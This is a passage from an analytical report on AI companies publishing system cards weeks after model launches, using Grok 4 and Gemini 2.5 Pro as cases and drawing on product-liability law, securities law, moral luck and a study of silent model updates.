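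A company might also miss its own deadline, or treat the short card as the final one. Either is easy to notice if the company gives a date for the full card, but not if it only says "forthcoming". Three weeks would be a reasonable limit, since the EU allows about that long.

The compromise of publishing a short card at launch is least suitable when testing is unfinished. The card would have to say that the company had not completed its tests for, say, biological weapons. Few companies would want to publish this alongside the announcement of their best model yet, and some would probably finish the tests before launching.

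## Does later publication make up for the earlier gap?

Later publication makes up for only part of the gap. People who choose or study a model after the card appears lose little, but any warnings in it come too late for those who have already relied on the model. Nobody can use a late card to question the release before it happens. The card's content also matters, because a card that covers only the current version of a model leaves the launch version undocumented.

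### What a late card can still do

Late publication harms research the least of a card's four uses. A scientist can copy or criticise a test in August as well as in July, although some researchers may have spent the intervening weeks repeating the company's work. Companies can also add useful results much later. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI included Grok 4's scores on three biology tests that were missing from Grok 4's own card. For example, Grok 4 scored 76% on questions about why laboratory experiments had failed, compared with 79% for humans. Anyone tracking how fast models improve at biology can use that figure, even though it came out more than four months after Grok 4's release.

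A late card also gives courts, regulators and journalists a record, but the company writes it with hindsight. An internal document dated before the release would be better evidence of what the company knew at the time.

For people deciding how to use a model, what they lose from a late card depends on whether they can reverse what they did before it was published. A business that adopts the model in its third month can read the card first. One that adopted it in the first week can still add a filter or cut off the model's access to email when it learns of a problem, but it can't recall emails the model has already sent, just as someone who has acted on bad medical advice can't undo that action.

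A late card is least useful to people who want to check the release decision. Outsiders may eventually be able to judge whether the company decided well, and their criticism might improve the next release. They can also press the company to restrict a model that it runs on its own servers. But by then millions of people may already depend on the model, which makes it harder to argue for restricting it than it would have been to argue against releasing it.

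### How much use took place without a card

One rough measure of the loss is the share of a model's use that took place before its card came out. The simplest estimate of that share is the publication gap divided by the time between the model's release and the release of the company's next main model.

Musk presented Grok 4 late on 9 July 2025, according to Axios, and Mitchell (2025), in *xAI launches Grok 4 and announces immediate model availability*, reported that users and businesses could use it immediately. xAI dated the Grok 4.1 card 17 November, 131 days later. Grok 4 had no card for 42 of those days, or about 32%. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, 238 days after Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no card for 22 of those days, or about 9%.

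These percentages are based on the assumption that people used each model equally every day. The share of use without a card is then G/T, where G is the gap and T is the whole period. If use grows in a straight line from zero, the share is (G/T)². If use is highest on the first day and falls in a straight line to zero, the share is 1 − (1 − G/T)².

| Model and document | Gap in days | Whole period in days | Steady use | Growing use | Falling use |
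|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, first card | 42 | 131 | 32% | 10% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first card | 22 | 238 | 9% | 1% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, dangerous-capability results | 45 | 238 | 19% | 4% | 34% |

There is some evidence that use of Grok 4 surged at launch. PPC Land's *xAI's Grok 4 drives 17% user surge amid intensifying AI search competition* reports estimates from Similarweb, a web analytics company. Active users rose by 10% on the day of the announcement and by 17% the next day, and app downloads rose by 51% on launch day. Even if use had stayed 17% above its later level for the whole gap, the share of use without a card would have risen only from 32% to 36%.

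But those figures count all Grok users, many of whom would have been using older models. Grok 4 was at first available through paid subscriptions, and Microsoft opened it to more Azure customers only after the card was published. Its use may therefore have grown over time, which would put the share below 32%.

The percentage is also a poor way to compare companies because it depends on how long a model lasts. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 451 days after GPT-4o, so GPT-4o had no card for about 19% of its time as OpenAI's main model. That looks better than Grok 4's 32%, but GPT-4o's users waited more than twice as long for a card. Many people also keep using an old model after its successor comes out, which lowers the percentage without helping anyone who used the model in the first weeks.

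Above all, this measures use without information, not harm. Most conversations during the gap would have gone the same way if the card had been available. A single conversation that aids a cyberattack could do more damage than all the others combined, and it could happen days after release or months later.

### What the law says about telling people afterwards

The law deals with late information through a seller's duty to warn customers after a sale and a company's duty to correct a statement that misled people. A later disclosure does not automatically excuse the first failure under either duty.

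#### Warning people after a sale

Most US states now require manufacturers to warn about some dangers that come to light after a sale. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012) sets out the American Law Institute's version of the rule. A seller must give a later warning if a reasonable person in its position would do so, which depends on four conditions:

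- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
- The seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
- The seller can reach those people, and they can act on the warning.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

In the case, Roderick Jenks was seriously injured when he fell from the back of a golf car during a race weekend in 2006. The manufacturer, Textron, had put a sticker on the dashboard, which would not have warned someone riding on the back. Three years before the accident, the family of a person who had died in a similar fall had asked Textron to put a warning on the back. Textron began doing so in 2008.

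The court allowed Jenks's side to present evidence that Textron should have warned people after the sale. The duty to warn after a sale can apply whether or not the product was defective when the company sold it. It adds to the duty to warn at the time of sale, so a company can fail at both. The 2008 warnings did not help Textron's case, because the court took them as support for the view that a reasonable seller could have thought a warning necessary.

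Courts are still working out how far product law applies to AI models. If they applied this rule, an AI company could identify and reach its customers more easily than Textron could, because it can message every account holder. But the rule covers only substantial risks, so it would leave out most of what a system card contains.

Riker Danzig's *After The Sale* explains that under New Jersey law, an adequate later warning can protect a seller that discovers a danger, or reasonably should have discovered it, after the product has left its control. That protection would not cover a test result that an AI company already had on release day. A court would therefore need to know when the company ran its tests, and the late cards for Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro don't give those dates.

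European law is moving in a similar direction. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the EU's new product liability rules apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. heise online's *Software providers beware* notes that a software maker's responsibility under these rules continues after the product goes on sale.

#### Correcting a misleading statement

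Securities law includes a duty to correct, which a federal appeals judge described in *Stransky v. Cummins Engine Company Inc* (Kanne, 1995). If a company makes a factual statement it believes to be true, and later learns that the statement was false when made, it must correct the statement within a reasonable time.

In April 1989 the engine maker Cummins told investors that costs were falling for the diesel engines it had redesigned to meet new emissions standards. Alan Stransky, a shareholder, alleged that the cost of warranty repairs was rising fast and that the directors knew this. The appeals court let him continue with the claim that Cummins should have corrected its statements about costs, but it refused to recognise a wider duty to update predictions that later events had made untrue.

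Akin Gump's *The Duties to Correct and Update* notes that many other courts discuss a duty to update, but that courts have usually hesitated to hold companies liable under either that duty or the duty to correct. The duty to correct is therefore a weak substitute for a deadline even in securities law, where it is best established.

A rule that required only corrections would also miss the companies that say least. Kanne noted that silence is not fraud unless the company has a duty to speak. A company that released a model with no card and no safety claims would have nothing to correct, while one that had reassured its customers might have something to correct. The rule would therefore give companies a reason to keep quiet at launch.

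In *Edwin Welsh v. William M. Mounger, II*, the court described a duty to correct misleading statements before the parties complete a deal. A chatbot subscriber makes a new deal each month. If the card comes out in the third week, the subscriber can read it before paying for the second month, but has already paid for the first.

### Does it matter if the late card contains nothing alarming?

If a company releases a model without a card, and the card it publishes six weeks later reports no serious danger, this does not by itself show that the omission hardly mattered.

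Philosophers discuss such cases as examples of moral luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes two normally conscientious drivers who forget to have their brakes checked. Both drivers' brakes fail, but only one driver has a child in front of him. Many people would blame that driver more. Yet it also seems right to judge people only for what they can control, and neither driver controlled where the child was.

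One solution is to say that the unlucky driver is responsible for the child's death but is no more blameworthy than the lucky one. That works fairly well for AI companies. If an undisclosed fault hurts someone, the company is responsible for the injury and may owe compensation. Another company that took the same risk without hurting anyone made an equally bad decision.

Courts make a similar distinction when a doctor fails to explain a risk. *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972) was about a 19-year-old whose surgeon had not mentioned a roughly 1% risk of paralysis from a back operation. The court held that such a patient must show that a prudent person would have refused the treatment if told about the kind of risk that led to the harm. Two doctors who withhold the same warning can therefore face very different claims, depending on what happens to their patients. For false statements to investors,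 Kanne quoted a stricter principle from an earlier case, under which a statement that was false when made does not become acceptable if it later turns out to be true.

If a late system card is reassuring, whether the company was lucky depends on what it knew at release. If it had finished its tests and the results were good, it took little risk with the public's safety, and users can complain only that they had to take its word for this. If it had not finished testing, it was lucky that the card turned out to be reassuring, and it took the same risk as a company that later finds a serious danger.

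Google's position with Gemini 2.5 Pro was somewhere between the two. Its alert thresholds were designed to leave room for error, so it would be unfair to say the model stayed below the critical levels by pure luck. But for 45 days, nobody outside Google could tell how far below those levels it was.

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can apply the principle of control consistently. Thomas Nagel pointed out that luck also affects our circumstances and characters, so if we discount everything outside a person's control, there may be nothing left to judge. We can judge a late card without settling that problem, because a company decides when to release a model and when to publish what it knows, and those decisions are open to criticism whatever the tests later show.

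### What a late card needs

Auditors face a related problem when they learn, after signing a report, that it might have been wrong. *AS 2905*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, tells the auditor to find out whether the new information is reliable and whether the facts existed on the date of the report. If people are still relying on the accounts and would care about the new facts, the auditor should advise the company to issue a revised version as soon as practicable, usually with a note explaining the reasons for the revision. If working out the effect would take a long investigation, the company should first tell the people known to be relying on the accounts to stop doing so.

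An AI company could repair most of what is repairable by following a similar routine. Its late card would need to include:

- **The date of first publication.** Readers can't calculate the gap from a "last updated" date alone.
- **The reason for the delay.** Unfinished tests are a much more serious reason than unfinished writing, and customers may want to treat the two differently.
- **What the company knew at release.** This means listing the tests it had completed by then, with dates, separately from anything it learned afterwards.
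- **The exact version it tested.** If the model has changed since launch, the card should cover both the launch version and the current one.

The company should also notify existing users, because people who have been using a model for six weeks have no reason to look for a new document about it. A short message in the app or an email to business customers would do. It should mention anything users should change or recheck, such as work they did with a feature that turned out to be unreliable.

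The two best-documented late cards meet these conditions only in part.

| Condition | Grok 4 card, August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro card, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of first publication | Only a "last updated" date | Only a "last updated" date |
| Reason for the delay | None | None |
| What the company knew at release | No test dates | Confidence from earlier tests of Gemini 2.0, but no test dates |
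| Exact version | The versions "now available" | The March and May versions, with separate results |

Google identified its model versions most clearly. It gave the full technical names of the March and May models used for its benchmark scores, so software developers could have compared them with the model name in their own programs. xAI distinguished between the consumer and business versions of Grok 4 but did not say how either had changed since July.

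Corrections need the same care. xAI noticed the mistake in its test of harmful requests while testing Grok 4.1, and disclosed it only in that model's card. The auditing standard similarly lets a company put a correction in its next set of accounts if they are about to come out. But investors expect to read each new set of accounts, whereas a business still using Grok 4 had little reason to open the card for Grok 4.1.

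### Is the documented model the one people are using?

Even a careful late card is useful only if it describes the model customers get. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines whether outsiders can confirm this. A silent update is an undisclosed change that noticeably affects how an AI system behaves. The company might retrain the model, rewrite its standing instructions, adjust a safety filter or send some requests to a different model, all without changing the name customers see.

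The study covered nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Abraham and Bucknall scored them on 29 questions about how they label versions, announce changes and link safety tests to products. The average score was 44% of the maximum. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 out of 37 points, and Meta scored lowest, with 8.

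| What outsiders could find | Companies |
|---|---|
| Model names with a date or version | 9 of 9 |
| Safety results given as numbers | 7 of 9 |
| A safety report that names the exact version tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way to confirm that the model in use is the one in the safety report | 0 of 9 |

Anthropic was the partial success. It said it ran the tests for Claude Opus 4.7 on the final released version, which it gives a fixed name. But some of its dangerous-capability scores were the highest from several internal versions, including ones without safeguards. Customers also have to trust Anthropic that the model answering them is the one it named.

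The more common problem is that a card does not say which dated version of a model produced its results. OpenAI's GPT-5 card reported safety results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while software developers could choose "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and it did not explain which dated version had produced which results. Chatbot users know even less, because none of the seven companies the study assessed on this point disclosed which dated version its chatbot was running.

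An unchanged name can mislead people about a model for a long time. DeepSeek kept offering a model called "deepseek-chat" while replacing the system behind it, and its release notes list ten versions over 19 months. DeepSeek announced those changes, so a careful customer could follow them. But someone who had read only the first safety report and saw the same name a year later would have wrongly concluded that the report still described the model.

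#### Why delay makes this worse

The longer a company waits to publish, the more chances it has had to change the model. xAI, for example, changed Grok 4's standing instructions between launching the model and publishing its card. It reported that adding its policy on harmful requests to those instructions greatly reduced the share of such requests that the model answered, so changing the instructions alone can make test results a poor guide to an earlier version.

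xAI does publish the instructions for its consumer products, so a researcher could compare the July and August texts. That would not show whether xAI had also changed its filters or the model itself. Testing the July version directly would be better, but only if the company still offers it. Once a company has withdrawn the launch version, outsiders can no longer check what a late card says about it, except against answers that someone happened to save.

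A card published at launch also becomes less accurate as the company changes the model. By the third month, a new card may describe the current product better and so be more useful to someone about to start using it, provided the card names the version. But it still leaves the launch version undocumented.

Outside tests could help close the gap, but Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies have terms that forbid such testing or might discourage it. Cohere explicitly bans benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader rules against using their services to compete with them, which a company could apply to someone who publishes test results.

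The study is limited because only one person did the scoring, although the other author checked the evidence, and both could use only what the companies make public. A company may keep excellent internal records of which version it tested. The study stresses that a low score is not a sign of misconduct.

The problem seems solvable. Replicate, a service that runs other developers' models, labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so the code changes if the contents do. An evaluator who records the code during a test can check months later whether the service still offers an identical version. If an AI company had recorded such a code on release day and included it in its late card, readers could at least have matched the results to the version that people used during the gap.
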